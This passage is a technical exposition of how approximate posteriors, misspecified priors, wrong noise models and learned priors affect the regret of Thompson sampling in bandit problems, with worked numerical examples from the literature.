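To describe errors in general, Phan and colleagues use the $\alpha$-divergence. If the exact posterior $P$ has density $p$ and the player draws from $Q$ with density $q$, it is

$$D_\alpha(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\right).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ averages $\ln(p/q)$ over the exact posterior. It is large if $Q$ leaves out values that are plausible under the posterior, but extra probability on implausible values adds little to it. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ averages $\ln(q/p)$ over the player's own draws, so it is large if $Q$ puts probability on implausible values, while leaving out plausible ones adds little. Variational inference, which fits a simple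 distribution to the posterior by optimisation, usually minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. If the posterior has two peaks, it tends to fit the larger one and miss the other.

Phan and colleagues give divergences of 2 for the wide player and 1.5 for the narrow one. For two arms and two Gaussians with the same mean, whose variances differ by the same factor on both arms, the KL divergence of the first from the second is $s-1-\ln s$, where $s$ is the first variance divided by the second. For the wide player, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ has $s = 1/4.5^2$ and is 2.06. For the narrow player, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ has $s=0.3^2$ and is 1.50. Both values stay the same in every round because $s$ does not depend on the data. They cannot be compared with each other because they measure the divergence in opposite directions. The reverse divergences are $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = 16.2$ for the wide player and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)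 = 7.7$ for the narrow one.

### Too narrow and too wide over many rounds

A simulation of 100 rounds cannot show how these losses grow. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) analyzes two Gaussian arms when the variance is $\rho<1$ times its correct value. The probability that the worse arm gets more than $x$ pulls then falls only as $x^{-\rho}$, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{1-\rho}$. The paper states this result for a player who assumes too little noise, which has the same effect as shrinking the posterior. For Phan and colleagues' narrow player, $\rho$ is 0.09, so regret grows almost as fast as $T^{0.91}$, which is close to linear.

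The exponent comes from bad luck on the best arm's first few pulls. Suppose its first $n$ rewards average $\delta$ below the other arm's mean, and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. In each round the player tries the arm again with probability roughly $e^{-n\delta^2/(2\rho\sigma^2)}$, so the player is stuck for $x$ rounds when $n\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is about $\rho\ln x$. If we ignore the small gap between the arms, rewards this low have probability about $e^{-n\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)} = x^{-\rho}$. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is the sum of $x^{-\rho}$ over $x$ from 1 to $T$. This sum is about $\ln T$ with the correct variance ($\rho=1$), which is the usual logarithmic regret, and about $2\sqrt{T}$ with half the correct variance ($\rho=1/2$).

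Even an exact sampler occasionally gets stuck on a suboptimal arm for a very long time. When the posterior variance is too small, this happens often enough to account for most of the average lost reward.

The narrow Gaussian player eventually returns to the best arm, because a Gaussian has no upper limit and a high draw will come sooner or later. A hard limit on the estimates is worse, because the player may never return. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies a line of people who each choose one arm after seeing the earlier results, and whose estimates stay inside a confidence interval with a width set by a parameter $\eta$. The probability that none of them tries the good arm is at least about $e^{-O(\eta)}$, however long the line is. This lower bound becomes harmless only when $\eta$ grows like $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of people in the line.

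Excess width costs much less in the long run. In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, Yan and Zhong (2026) multiply the variance of Gaussian draws by a factor $c$. With noise of variance 1, they prove that an arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best gets about

$$\frac{2c\,\ln(T/c)}{\Delta^2}$$

pulls. Their proof is for a $c$ that grows with $T$, though it may grow as slowly as one likes. The cost is roughly proportional to $c$ and still logarithmic in $T$. By this formula, a player whose standard deviation is 4.5 times too large has up to about 20 times the regret of an exact one. Widening also has a benefit once the experiment is over. It makes the number of pulls of each arm predictable, and ordinary confidence intervals for the arms' means are then valid.

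This difference in lost reward explains why theorists widen posteriors on purpose, as Agrawal and Goyal do for linear bandits. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) widens the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each payout counts as a fraction of an observation. With a power proportional to $1/d$ for $d$ features, the paper proves regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\ln T$.

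### Why a small divergence does not prevent linear regret

The distorted Gaussians shrink as the exact posterior does, but an arbitrary sampler may not. Phan and colleagues proved that, for every $\alpha$, regret can fail to be sublinear even if $D_\alpha(P_t,Q_t)$ stays below some $\epsilon$ in every round.

Their Theorem 1 covers $\alpha>0$. Suppose arm 1 is the better of two arms. The faulty sampler takes the exact posterior, divides its density by a constant $b>1$ wherever arm 1 comes out ahead, and moves the removed probability to the region where arm 2 does. However much data the player has, the chance of pulling arm 1 is then at most $1/b$. Where arm 1 is ahead, $\ln(p/q)$ equals $\ln b$, and elsewhere it is negative, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is at most $\ln b$. A divergence of $\epsilon$ therefore allows a loss of at least

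$$\Delta\,(1-e^{-\epsilon})$$

in every round, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the arms.

The size of $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is a poor predictor of regret. A divergence of 0.051 is enough for a constant 5% chance of choosing the wrong arm. If the gap between the arms is 0.1, a player with that error loses 50 over 10,000 rounds and 5,000 over a million. If the noise has standard deviation 0.2, the KL divergence between the two arms is $0.1^2/(2\times0.2^2) = 0.125$, so a player at the Lai-Robbins rate pulls the worse arm $\ln(10{,}000)/0.125 \approx 74$ times in 10,000 rounds and loses about 7. Over a million rounds, that player loses about 11. The wide Gaussian player has a divergence 40 times as large as 0.051, but would lose about 175 over a million rounds by Yan and Zhong's leading term.

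Theorem 2 covers $\alpha<1$ and uses the feedback loop. Here the sampler deletes the region of the posterior where arm 1 is better and rescales the rest, so the player always pulls arm 2. If $z$ is the posterior probability that arm 2 is better, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln(1/z)$, which stays small as long as $z$ does not fall. Phan and colleagues keep $z$ from falling by choosing a prior in which arm 2's mean is independent of the difference between the arms. For example, arm 1 could be a standard drug plus an additive of unknown effect, and arm 2 the standard drug alone. Giving patients only the standard drug reveals nothing about the additive, so $z$ stays at its prior value.

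The trap can also occur with a less special prior. In the simulation with independent arms, a player who pulls only arm 2 learns that arm 2's mean is 0.5. The prior for arm 1 still gives a 79% chance that arm 1 is worse, so the divergence settles at 0.24.

Two samplers can be equally far from the posterior but spread their losses very differently across problems. Suppose that arm 1 is 0.1 better than arm 2 in one problem out of 20, and 0.1 worse in the others. If pulling arm 2 reveals nothing about the difference, a player who never tries arm 1 is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the right choice probabilities in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, that player loses 1,000 in the problem where arm 1 is better and nothing in the other 19. A player who knows the better arm but still pulls the worse one 5% of the time is also at a distance of 0.05, and loses 50 in every problem. The average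 loss is 50 in both cases.

### What forced exploration repairs

Only the first of these two players would gain from an occasional random pull. Phan and colleagues' Theorem 3 generalizes this for $\alpha\le0$. In round $t$ the player picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $p_t$, and otherwise draws from the faulty sampler. If the probabilities $p_t$ shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, as with $p_t = 1/t$, regret is sublinear for any bound $\epsilon$ on the divergence, however large.

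The proof has two steps. Every arm gets infinitely many pulls, so the exact posterior probability of the best arm tends to 1. The bounded divergence then drags the sampler along. At $\alpha=0$ the divergence contains, for each worse arm, the term

$$Q_t(\text{arm})\,\ln\frac{Q_t(\text{arm})}{P_t(\text{arm})},$$

where $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the probabilities that the posterior and the sampler give to that arm being best. As $P_t$ goes to zero, the term would grow without limit unless $Q_t$ also went to zero. The random pulls add little regret because their share of the rounds vanishes, unlike the fixed share in $\epsilon$-greedy exploration.

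With $\alpha>0$ the second step fails. The sampler of Theorem 1 does not follow the posterior even when the posterior is correct, so better data cannot correct the sampler. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, both kinds of failure are possible.

Theorem 3 does not establish how quickly regret per round falls. With $p_t=1/t$ and two arms, the player makes only about ten random pulls in 10,000 rounds, about five of each arm. If the prior is badly wrong, so few random pulls could take a very long time to correct it.

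The repair also worked on approximations used in practice. Phan and colleagues simulated 50 arms with correlated means for 3,000 rounds. They tested variational inference that ignores the correlations, and ensemble sampling, which replaces the posterior with a few fitted models (here, five). Pulling a random arm with probability $50/t$, about 250 times in all, lowered the regret of both methods.

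### How quickly the error has to shrink

A sampler can also improve as data arrive. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, give an example that relates the speed of improvement to regret. Two arms have means of 1 and 0, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and standard normal priors. The player samples arm 1 exactly. For arm 2, after $n$ samples, the player draws from the exact posterior with probability $1-n^{-a}$ and otherwise uses the value 2. The total variation error is at most $n^{-a}$. A value of 2 almost always beats the draw for arm 1, so the player pulls arm 2 with probability of at least about $n^{-a}$. Since $n$ is never larger than the number of rounds, regret is at least of order

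$$\sum_{t=1}^T t^{-a} \approx \frac{T^{1-a}}{1-a}$$

for $a<1$. An error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore costs at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. The sum is logarithmic only if $a = 1$, so logarithmic regret requires an error of order $1/n$ or smaller in examples like this one. Mazumdar and colleagues print the condition as $\Omega(1/n)$, which would mean an error of at least that order, but their argument supports $O(1/n)$.

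The number of extra pulls also depends on whether $n$ counts all rounds or only pulls of arm 2. If the error is $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, the player makes about 10 extra pulls of arm 2 in 10,000 rounds. If it is $1/n$ after $n$ pulls of arm 2, the error shrinks only when the player pulls that arm. The number of pulls then grows as $dn/dt = 1/n$, which gives $n=\sqrt{2T}$ after $T$ rounds, or about 141 in 10,000 rounds.

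The requirement applies to errors that put probability far from the truth. Mazumdar and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for approximate samplers whose typical distance from the posterior shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate at which the posterior narrows. They control how often a draw lands far away.

### Bounding the error from both sides

The samplers in Theorems 1 and 2 are possible because each theorem bounds the divergence in only one direction, and bounding both directions rules them out. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) assumes that $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ are both at most $\epsilon$ for every arm. Its player pulls the arm with the highest quantile of $Q$ instead of drawing at random. For success-or-failure payouts, the paper proves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$,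 up to logarithmic factors.

The choice of quantile is what makes this work. Bayesian quantile rules normally leave a probability of about $1/t$ above the quantile, but here the player leaves about $1/\sqrt{t}$. If $Q$ gives probability $u$ to values above some level, the bound on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ forces the exact posterior to give them at least

$$u\,e^{-(\epsilon+\ln 2)/u}.$$

With $u = 1/\sqrt{t}$ this is roughly $e^{-C\sqrt{t}}$ for a constant $C$. After $n$ pulls of a worse arm, the exact posterior probability that it matches the best arm is about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}}$, so the player stops overrating it once $n$ is of order $\sqrt{t}$. With $u=1/t$ the same argument would allow $n$ to grow in proportion to $t$, making the guarantee worthless. The bound on $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ keeps the best arm's quantile from falling too low.

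For linear bandits, Huang and colleagues (the 2024 paper) need one bounded $\alpha$-divergence with $\alpha>1$ and another with $\alpha<0$. Take $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=-1$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, any event with exact posterior probability $p$ then has a probability $q$ under the sampler that satisfies

$$\frac{p^2}{1+2\epsilon} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \sqrt{(1+2\epsilon)\,p}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $p = 0.01$, $q$ can be anywhere between 0.00005 and 0.14. This constraint is very loose, but it stops the player from dropping an arm that is still possible under the posterior, and from continuing to play one that has been ruled out.

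Under these conditions, linear Thompson sampling and LinBUCB, a quantile rule for linear bandits, have the same order of regret as with an exact posterior for any finite $\epsilon$, but the constants can be much worse. The proof for Thompson sampling needs a minimum probability of an optimistic draw, which is 0.159 for a Gaussian. With $\alpha=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.0084, and one factor in the regret bound rises from 26 to 478. At the same $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, LinBUCB must use at least the 99.2% quantile instead of the 84% quantile.

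These theorems treat a widened posterior as the exact distribution, and the extra width grows with the number of features and, slowly, with time. Without the widening, the two conditions would not be enough to keep Thompson sampling's regret low. A Gaussian with a tenth of the correct variance satisfies them if the first $\alpha$ is close to 1, but by Fan and Glynn's result its regret grows almost as fast as $T^{0.9}$.

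### Worst cases and ordinary errors

The linear-regret examples rely on an error that points in the same harmful direction in every round. In Theorem 1, the sampler shifts probability to the arm that happens to be worse, and shifting it the other way would have lowered regret. Ordinary approximations may err in different directions from round to round, or improve as data arrive, and these theorems don't establish how often a real sampler behaves like the constructed ones. Huang and colleagues caution that a method with a bound on only one divergence may still do well. In their simulations of linear bandits with 10 arms and 5 to 20 features, an approximation that avoids inverting the full covariance matrix had regret similar to that of the exact versions.

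Those simulations lasted 500 or 1,000 rounds. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.2, a constant 5% chance of choosing the wrong arm produces less cumulative regret than the Lai-Robbins term until about round 1,100. A simulation as short as those could easily miss an error that leads to linear regret.

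## What does a wrong prior or noise model cost, and can the prior be learned?

A player who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can still get the wrong posterior, because the player has to choose the prior and the noise model. A wrong prior is less dangerous than the faulty samplers of Phan and colleagues, since its influence shrinks with every pull of the arm it is wrong about. But the prior also affects how often the player pulls that arm, and this causes most of the harm.

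### How likely the prior makes the truth

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied the smallest case, with two arms and two candidate models, one of them true. The worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T/\rho}$ when the prior probability $\rho$ of the true model is small, and of order $\sqrt{(1-\rho)T}$ when $\rho$ is close to 1.

In Liu and Li's hard problem for a small prior probability $\rho$ of the true model, arm 2 has a mean of 1/2 under both models, so pulling it gives no evidence about which is true. Arm 1 has a mean of $1/2+\Delta$ under the true model and $1/2-\Delta$ under the false one, with $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{8\rho T}$. The player pulls arm 1 only after drawing the true model. With $\rho=0.01$ and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, $\Delta$ is 0.035, and the player at first pulls arm 1 in about 1% of rounds. At that rate, the player would pull it about 100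 times. Each pull gives about $8\Delta^2 = 0.01$ nats of evidence, so 100 pulls give about 1 nat, but the player needs 4.6 to make the two models equally likely. By a rough calculation, the average loss is about 300, compared with 354 if the player never pulled arm 1. The lower bound that Liu and Li prove has a much smaller constant and guarantees a loss of only about 4.

In the matching problem for a large $\rho$, arm 1 is the known arm. Arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by $\Delta$ under the true model and better by $\Delta$ under the false one, so the player loses reward only after drawing the false model. With $\rho = 0.99$ and the same $\Delta$, the average loss over 10,000 rounds is at most about 3.6.

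That last figure follows from the fact on which Liu and Li build their proofs. Let $p_t$ be the posterior probability of the true model, and let $\ell_\eta(x)$ be the probability of payout $x$ under model $\eta$, with $\ell_*$ for the true one. Whichever arm the player pulls,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_{t+1}}\right] = \sum_x \ell_*(x)\,\frac{\sum_\eta p_t(\eta)\,\ell_\eta(x)}{p_t\,\ell_*(x)} = \frac{1}{p_t},$$

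because $\ell_*$ cancels and the remaining probabilities add up to one. The average of $1/p_t$ therefore never changes. One consequence is that the posterior probability of the truth drops to a tenth of its starting value in at most one run out of ten.

The upper bounds cover only two arms and two models, but the lower bounds extend to any countable set of models without special structure. Zhang's example with 100,000 equally likely models has $\rho = 1/100{,}000$. At $T = 100{,}000$ rounds, $\sqrt{T/\rho}$ equals $T$, so the formula would place no useful limit on regret.

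### Two bounds for any wrong prior

The next two results allow the prior to be wrong in any way. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two Thompson samplers on the same problems, which nature draws from a prior $P$. One player uses $P$ and the other uses a wrong prior $P'$. If the best and worst arms never differ by more than $B$ in mean reward, the players' expected total rewards over $T$ rounds differ by at most

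$$2\,T^2 B\;\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The proof first bounds the distance between the two posteriors. Averaged over the histories that arise under $P$, the total variation distance between them is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ in any round. The factor of 2 appears because the wrong prior gives wrong probabilities for both the history and the arms' means. Two players with the same history therefore choose different arms with probability at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ in that round, and the probability that they ever choose different arms is at most $T$ times that. Once they have done so, they can differ by at most $B$ per round, or $BT$ in total. For a player who takes $k$ posterior draws per round and follows the highest value among them, the bound is $k$ times as large.

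The factor $T^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem with many more arms than rounds, in which one ordinary arm gives a reward of nearly 1 and the rest give almost nothing. A special arm gives a reward of 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise gives a tiny reward whose size identifies the good ordinary arm. The player with the right prior tries the special arm with probability about $\epsilon$ in each round and knows the best arm from then on. The other player's prior gives the special arm no chance of being best, so that player never tries it and keeps guessing among the ordinary arms. In each round, the first player therefore has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of gaining nearly 1 in every remaining round, for a total expected advantage of about $\epsilon T^2/2$, a quarter of the upper bound.

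Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, obtain a different bound by comparing two worlds instead of two players. Suppose that the $K$ arms are independent, that payouts lie between 0 and 1, and that each arm's mean comes from a prior $\nu$, while the player believes it comes from $\nu'$. Then the expected regret per round is at most

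$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu')}.$$

The first term is Russo and Van Roy's bound, which holds in an imaginary world where the player's prior is right. To compare that world with the real one, suppose a table of payouts is filled in before play begins, with one row per arm, and each pull reveals the next entry in that arm's row. The player's regret per round is then between 0 and 1 and depends only on the table and the player's own random draws. The payouts in a row carry no more information about which prior is right than the arm's true mean does, so the KL divergence between the two versions of the whole table is at most $K\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\nu')$. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected regret per round then differs between the two worlds by at most the second term. This error does not build up from round to round, because the wrong prior changes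 only the distribution of the table.

### Ten arms and a hundred rounds

With 10 arms, 100 rounds and a KL divergence of 0.001 per arm, the penalty is $\sqrt{5\times0.001} = 0.07$ per round, or about 7 in total. The first term adds 34. A KL divergence of 0.001 is a very small error. For example, if the true success rates are uniformly distributed, a player who assumes Beta(1.045, 1) makes an error of about this size and expects each arm to have a success rate of 0.511 instead of 0.5.

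The other bound, from Simchowitz and colleagues, uses the total variation distance between the joint priors over all ten arms. Their joint KL divergence is 0.01, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most 0.07. At that distance the bound is $2\times100^2\times0.07 \approx 1{,}400$, although the loss over 100 rounds cannot exceed 100. For the Beta example, the distance is about 0.056 and the bound is about 1,100.

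The first bound can also be the tighter one. If the player's prior rules out something whose true probability is one in a million, the KL divergence is infinite and the second bound is useless, while the first limits the loss to 0.02. The special-arm example is such a case.

Both bounds are loose for ordinary errors. With ten arms, the KL penalty reaches 1 per round, the largest possible loss, when the divergence is 0.2 per arm. A player who assumes Beta(2,1) when the success rates are uniformly distributed exceeds that threshold, with a divergence of 0.31 per arm, but this error amounts to one imaginary success per arm, which a few real pulls would outweigh.

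### Does the prior wash out?

A penalty that stays the same in every round is consistent with the classical guarantees of Kaufmann and colleagues and of Agrawal and Goyal, under which a player with a uniform prior has logarithmic regret whatever the true means are. Those guarantees fix the problem and the prior and let the number of rounds $T$ grow, while the lower bounds choose a new problem or a new prior for each $T$. In Liu and Li's example, the gap between the arms shrinks as $T$ grows.

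Cai and colleagues also let the prior depend on $T$ in their example showing that the penalty can be real. Each arm is either safe, with a known success rate of 1/2, or risky, with a rate of 3/4 (good) or 1/4 (bad). The player can see which arms are risky. Half of the risky arms are good, but the player's prior gives each a probability of only $1/T^2$ of being good. Over $T$ rounds, the player tries any risky arm with a probability of at most about $K/T$, and so loses 1/4 per round whenever both a good risky arm and a safe arm are available. If the player instead kept the prior for $T=100$, which gives each risky arm a 1 in 10,000 chance of being good, and continued past round 100, they would usually find a good one within tens of thousands of rounds.

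This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the KL divergence in it grows as $\frac12\ln T$. At 100 rounds it is already 1.96 per arm, which makes the penalty larger than 1 for ten arms. If the divergence stays fixed while $T$ grows, the loss per round does go to zero. To see why, consider the problems on which the player loses more than some fixed amount per round. The player's own prior gives them a total probability $m$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ at most, since the player does well on average under that prior. The true prior can then give them a probability of at most

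$$\frac{K\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\nu') + \ln 2}{\ln(1/m)}.$$

This shrinks as $1/\ln T$, which is slow enough that a wrong prior can matter for a very long time.

### A wrong noise level

The effect of assuming the wrong noise variance does not shrink as data accumulate. The prior acts like a fixed number of imaginary pulls, but the assumed noise variance sets the weight of every real pull. A player who assumes half the true variance counts each payout as two, however many there are, which is why their regret grows as a power of $T$, as an earlier section described.

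Fan and Glynn also show that a method can be fragile even when its noise level is exactly right. If a method reaches the lowest possible expected regret, its regret has a very heavy tail, that of a Cauchy distribution cut off at $T$. This is the power law from the earlier section at the correct variance, where the chance of pulling a worse arm more than $x$ times falls as about $1/x$. The average number of pulls of that arm grows only as $\ln T$, but the average squared number grows as about $2T$. Over 10,000 rounds, with constants left out, the average is 9 and the standard deviation is about 140.

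More exploration makes the tail of the regret distribution thinner. Fan and Glynn prove a sharp trade-off for upper-confidence-bound methods between the amount of exploration and the exponent of the tail. By the rough argument behind the power law, assuming $c$ times the true variance gives a tail of about $x^{-c}$. Assuming twice the expected variance roughly doubles the regret, as in Yan and Zhong's formula, but keeps it logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice as large as expected.

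The player can also estimate the noise from the payouts, but then needs a prior for the variance. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, study Gaussian arms with unknown means and variances, using priors proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-1-\alpha}$. Thompson sampling reaches the lowest possible long-run regret for every $\alpha<0$, which includes the uniform prior on the variance ($\alpha=-1$). Two standard uninformative priors do worse. With the reference prior ($\alpha=0$), long-run regret can be higher than the minimum, and with the Jeffreys prior ($\alpha=1/2$), it can grow as a power of $T$. For success-or-failure payouts, by contrast, the uniform and Jeffreys priors are equally good in the long run.

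The trouble comes when an arm's first few payouts happen to be low and close together, because the player then concludes that the arm is poor and that its payouts hardly vary. Suppose the best arm has a standard deviation of 1, the other arm is known to have a mean of 0, and the best arm's first two payouts are $-0.50$ and $-0.52$. Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior for the best arm's mean is a Student distribution with two degrees of freedom and a very small scale. The player picks the best arm only when a draw from this posterior exceeds 0, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds.

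To see where the threshold at $\alpha=0$ comes from, let $S$ be the sum of squared deviations after $n$ pulls. If the average is too low and $S$ is small, the chance per round that the player tries the arm again is proportional to $S^{(n-1+2\alpha)/2}$. The chance that $S$ is below some small $s$ is proportional to $s^{(n-1)/2}$. Combining the two, the player waits for more than $x$ rounds with a probability of order

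$$x^{-(n-1)/(n-1+2\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, this probability is $1/x$ for every $n$, which adds a multiple of $\ln T$ to the average wait. With the Jeffreys prior and two initial pulls per arm, it is $x^{-1/2}$, which adds a multiple of $\sqrt T$. With a uniform prior on the variance and five initial pulls per arm, it falls as $x^{-2}$, so the average wait stays bounded. Honda and Takemura note that the large averages come from rare, very bad runs, and that the two standard priors ($\alpha=0$ and Jeffreys) otherwise do well.

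### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

An informative prior helps when it is correct. If a correct prior gives an arm a probability below $1/T$ of being the best, Thompson sampling pulls that arm less than once on average over $T$ rounds. Cai and colleagues use this to derive a regret bound that depends mainly on how many arms remain plausible. With 1,000 arms, 10,000 rounds and a prior that leaves 20 plausible arms, the bound is 0.18 per round, compared with 0.59 without the prior information.

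A player who faces many problems, or tasks, drawn from the same unknown prior can estimate that prior from the earlier tasks. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) puts a second prior, a distribution over the possible priors, on top of the first. At the start of each task, the player draws one prior from this distribution and uses it for ordinary Thompson sampling until the task ends. The player then updates the distribution with the task's results.

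Over $m$ tasks of $n$ rounds each, the extra regret from not knowing the prior at the start is bounded by order $\sqrt m\,n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues has the same form, because the error in the learned prior after $s$ tasks is of order $1/\sqrt s$, the bound multiplies this error by $n^2$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt s$ over $m$ tasks is about $2\sqrt m$. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (Basu, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) lowers the bound to order $\sqrt m\,n$ by keeping the uncertainty about the prior in the posterior during each task, instead of committing to one drawn prior. With 100 rounds per task and constants left out, the extra regret per task falls below 1 after 100 million tasks under the first bound and after 10,000 under the second. The analysis in *Meta-Thompson Sampling* uses only one pull of each arm per task to learn the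 prior, which the paper calls conservative.

One success-or-failure pull per task reveals only the mean of the prior. For example, an arm succeeds half the time on its first pull under both Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10). Two pulls of the same arm in one task can distinguish these priors, because the probability that both pulls succeed is 0.33 under Beta(1,1) and 0.26 under Beta(10,10). Simchowitz and colleagues use this idea to estimate the prior from a block of exploratory tasks, then run Thompson sampling with the estimate. The number of tasks needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the true prior grows roughly as $K^2/\epsilon^2$ for independent Beta arms, and as $K^4/\epsilon^2$ in their guarantee for Gaussian arms with unknown correlations.

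Their simulations show that the correlations can be worth learning. In one, six arms form two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, and each task lasts only ten rounds. A player who had learned the means and correlations from 5,000 tasks did about as well as a player who knew the true prior. The performance of a player who learned only the means levelled off much lower.

Thompson sampling does not look ahead, even with a perfect prior. Another of their simulations has 20 arms, 16 possible tasks and noise-free payouts. Four of the arms reveal which task the player is in, but none of them is the best arm in any task, so Thompson sampling with the true prior never pulls them. The knowledge-gradient method, which chooses arms for how much the next result will improve later choices, pulled them first and earned much more.

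Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, extend the approach to problems in which each action changes the situation the player faces next. They estimate the mean and covariance of a Gaussian prior, then widen it by adding a constant to each variance, a technique from Bastani, Simchi-Levi and Zhu's work on pricing. This guards against underestimating the covariance, which would make the player too confident in the learned prior.

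In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, the player recommends products to a series of customers. Each customer receives 200 sequences of five recommendations, chosen from ten products. Thompson sampling had 32% more Bayesian regret without the learned prior than with it. The paper reports this figure at 200 customers, although it lists 100 in its settings. The learned prior did slightly better than the supposedly true one, which they attribute to errors in computing the true prior and to the widening. Their theory guarantees an advantage only once the number of customers exceeds the order of $N^2H^2$, where $N$ is the number of sequences per customer and $H$ is the length of each. That is a million here, so the gain appeared with far fewer customers than the proof requires.

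### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model can represent a population of arms that falls into several distinct clusters, which a Gaussian prior can't, because it generates each sample from random noise through a chain of small steps. A designer can train it on the arms of earlier tasks. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) uses such a model as the prior for bandits in which each of $K$ arms has its own vector of $d$ weights. The steps of the chain are hidden variables that all the arms share. Each round, the player draws the hidden variables from their posterior, draws each arm's weights given those variables, and pulls the arm with the highest predicted reward under those weights. A reward from one arm updates the posterior over the hidden variables, and through it the estimates for all the other arms.

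The sharing saves a lot of computation and memory. A joint Gaussian posterior for all the arms needs a covariance matrix with $K^2d^2$ entries, which is 2.5 billion for 10,000 arms with five weights each. A chain of $L$ steps needs memory of order $(L+K)d^2$, or about 250,000 entries for the same arms when $L=4$. For a simpler version with one layer of shared variables, Aouali proves a Bayesian regret bound of order $\sqrt{TdK_{\text{eff}}}$, up to logarithmic factors, where the effective number of arms $K_{\text{eff}}$ can be much smaller than $K$. In experiments, this version's advantage grew with the number of arms.

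The update is exact only if every step of the chain is linear with Gaussian noise. The steps of a neural diffusion model are nonlinear, so the player has to approximate the posterior. The approximate posterior can be wrong both because the learned prior is inaccurate and because of the kind of sampling error Phan and colleagues studied.

### When new tasks differ from the old ones

A learned prior is wrong if the new tasks come from a different distribution than the tasks it was learned from. Simchowitz and colleagues draw every task in their simulations from the same prior, and Zhou and colleagues test a prior of the wrong shape, so neither group tests a change in the tasks. But the effect of such a change is easy to calculate in a simple case.

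Suppose one arm has a known mean reward of 0.5, and in thousands of earlier tasks the other arm's mean was about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the new task, the second arm's mean is 0.7. With a prior learned from the earlier tasks, Thompson sampling tries this arm only if its draw exceeds 0.5, which is four standard deviations above the prior mean and happens about once in 31,600 rounds. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior also carries as much weight as 100 pulls, so a single good result changes little. The general bounds don't help here, because the KL divergence between the old prior and an equally narrow one around 0.7 is 32 nats.

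Adding 0.01 to the prior variance raises the standard deviation to 0.11. The player then tries the arm in 3.7% of rounds, so the first try comes after about 27 rounds on average. The prior now has only as much weight as 20 pulls. If the tasks have not changed, the wider prior lowers the expected payout by about 0.007 per round at first, and by less as payouts come in.

Overestimating the arm's mean loses much less reward than underestimating it. If the mean was about 0.7 in the earlier tasks and is 0.3 in the new one, the player pulls the arm straight away. The estimate falls to 0.5 after about 100 pulls, by which point the player has lost about 20 in reward. The player who wrongly expects 0.3 loses about 6,300 on average before first trying the arm.

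## Which parts of the uncertainty have to be right?

In any one round, Thompson sampling uses the posterior only to determine which arm has the highest draw. A large error in the posterior can therefore leave the next choice unchanged, but an error that ordinary forecast tests miss can keep the player from trying the best arm.

### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a player who chooses between two coins and wants as many heads as possible. The player knows that the first coin is fair. The second always lands the same way, but the player does not know which way and considers heads and tails equally likely. So the player's forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins.

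The best plan is to toss the second coin once, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin for good. Over 100 rounds this gives 74.75 heads on average, compared with 50 for a player who only tosses the fair coin. The player learns the second coin's chance of heads from a single toss of it, and learns nothing from tossing the fair coin.

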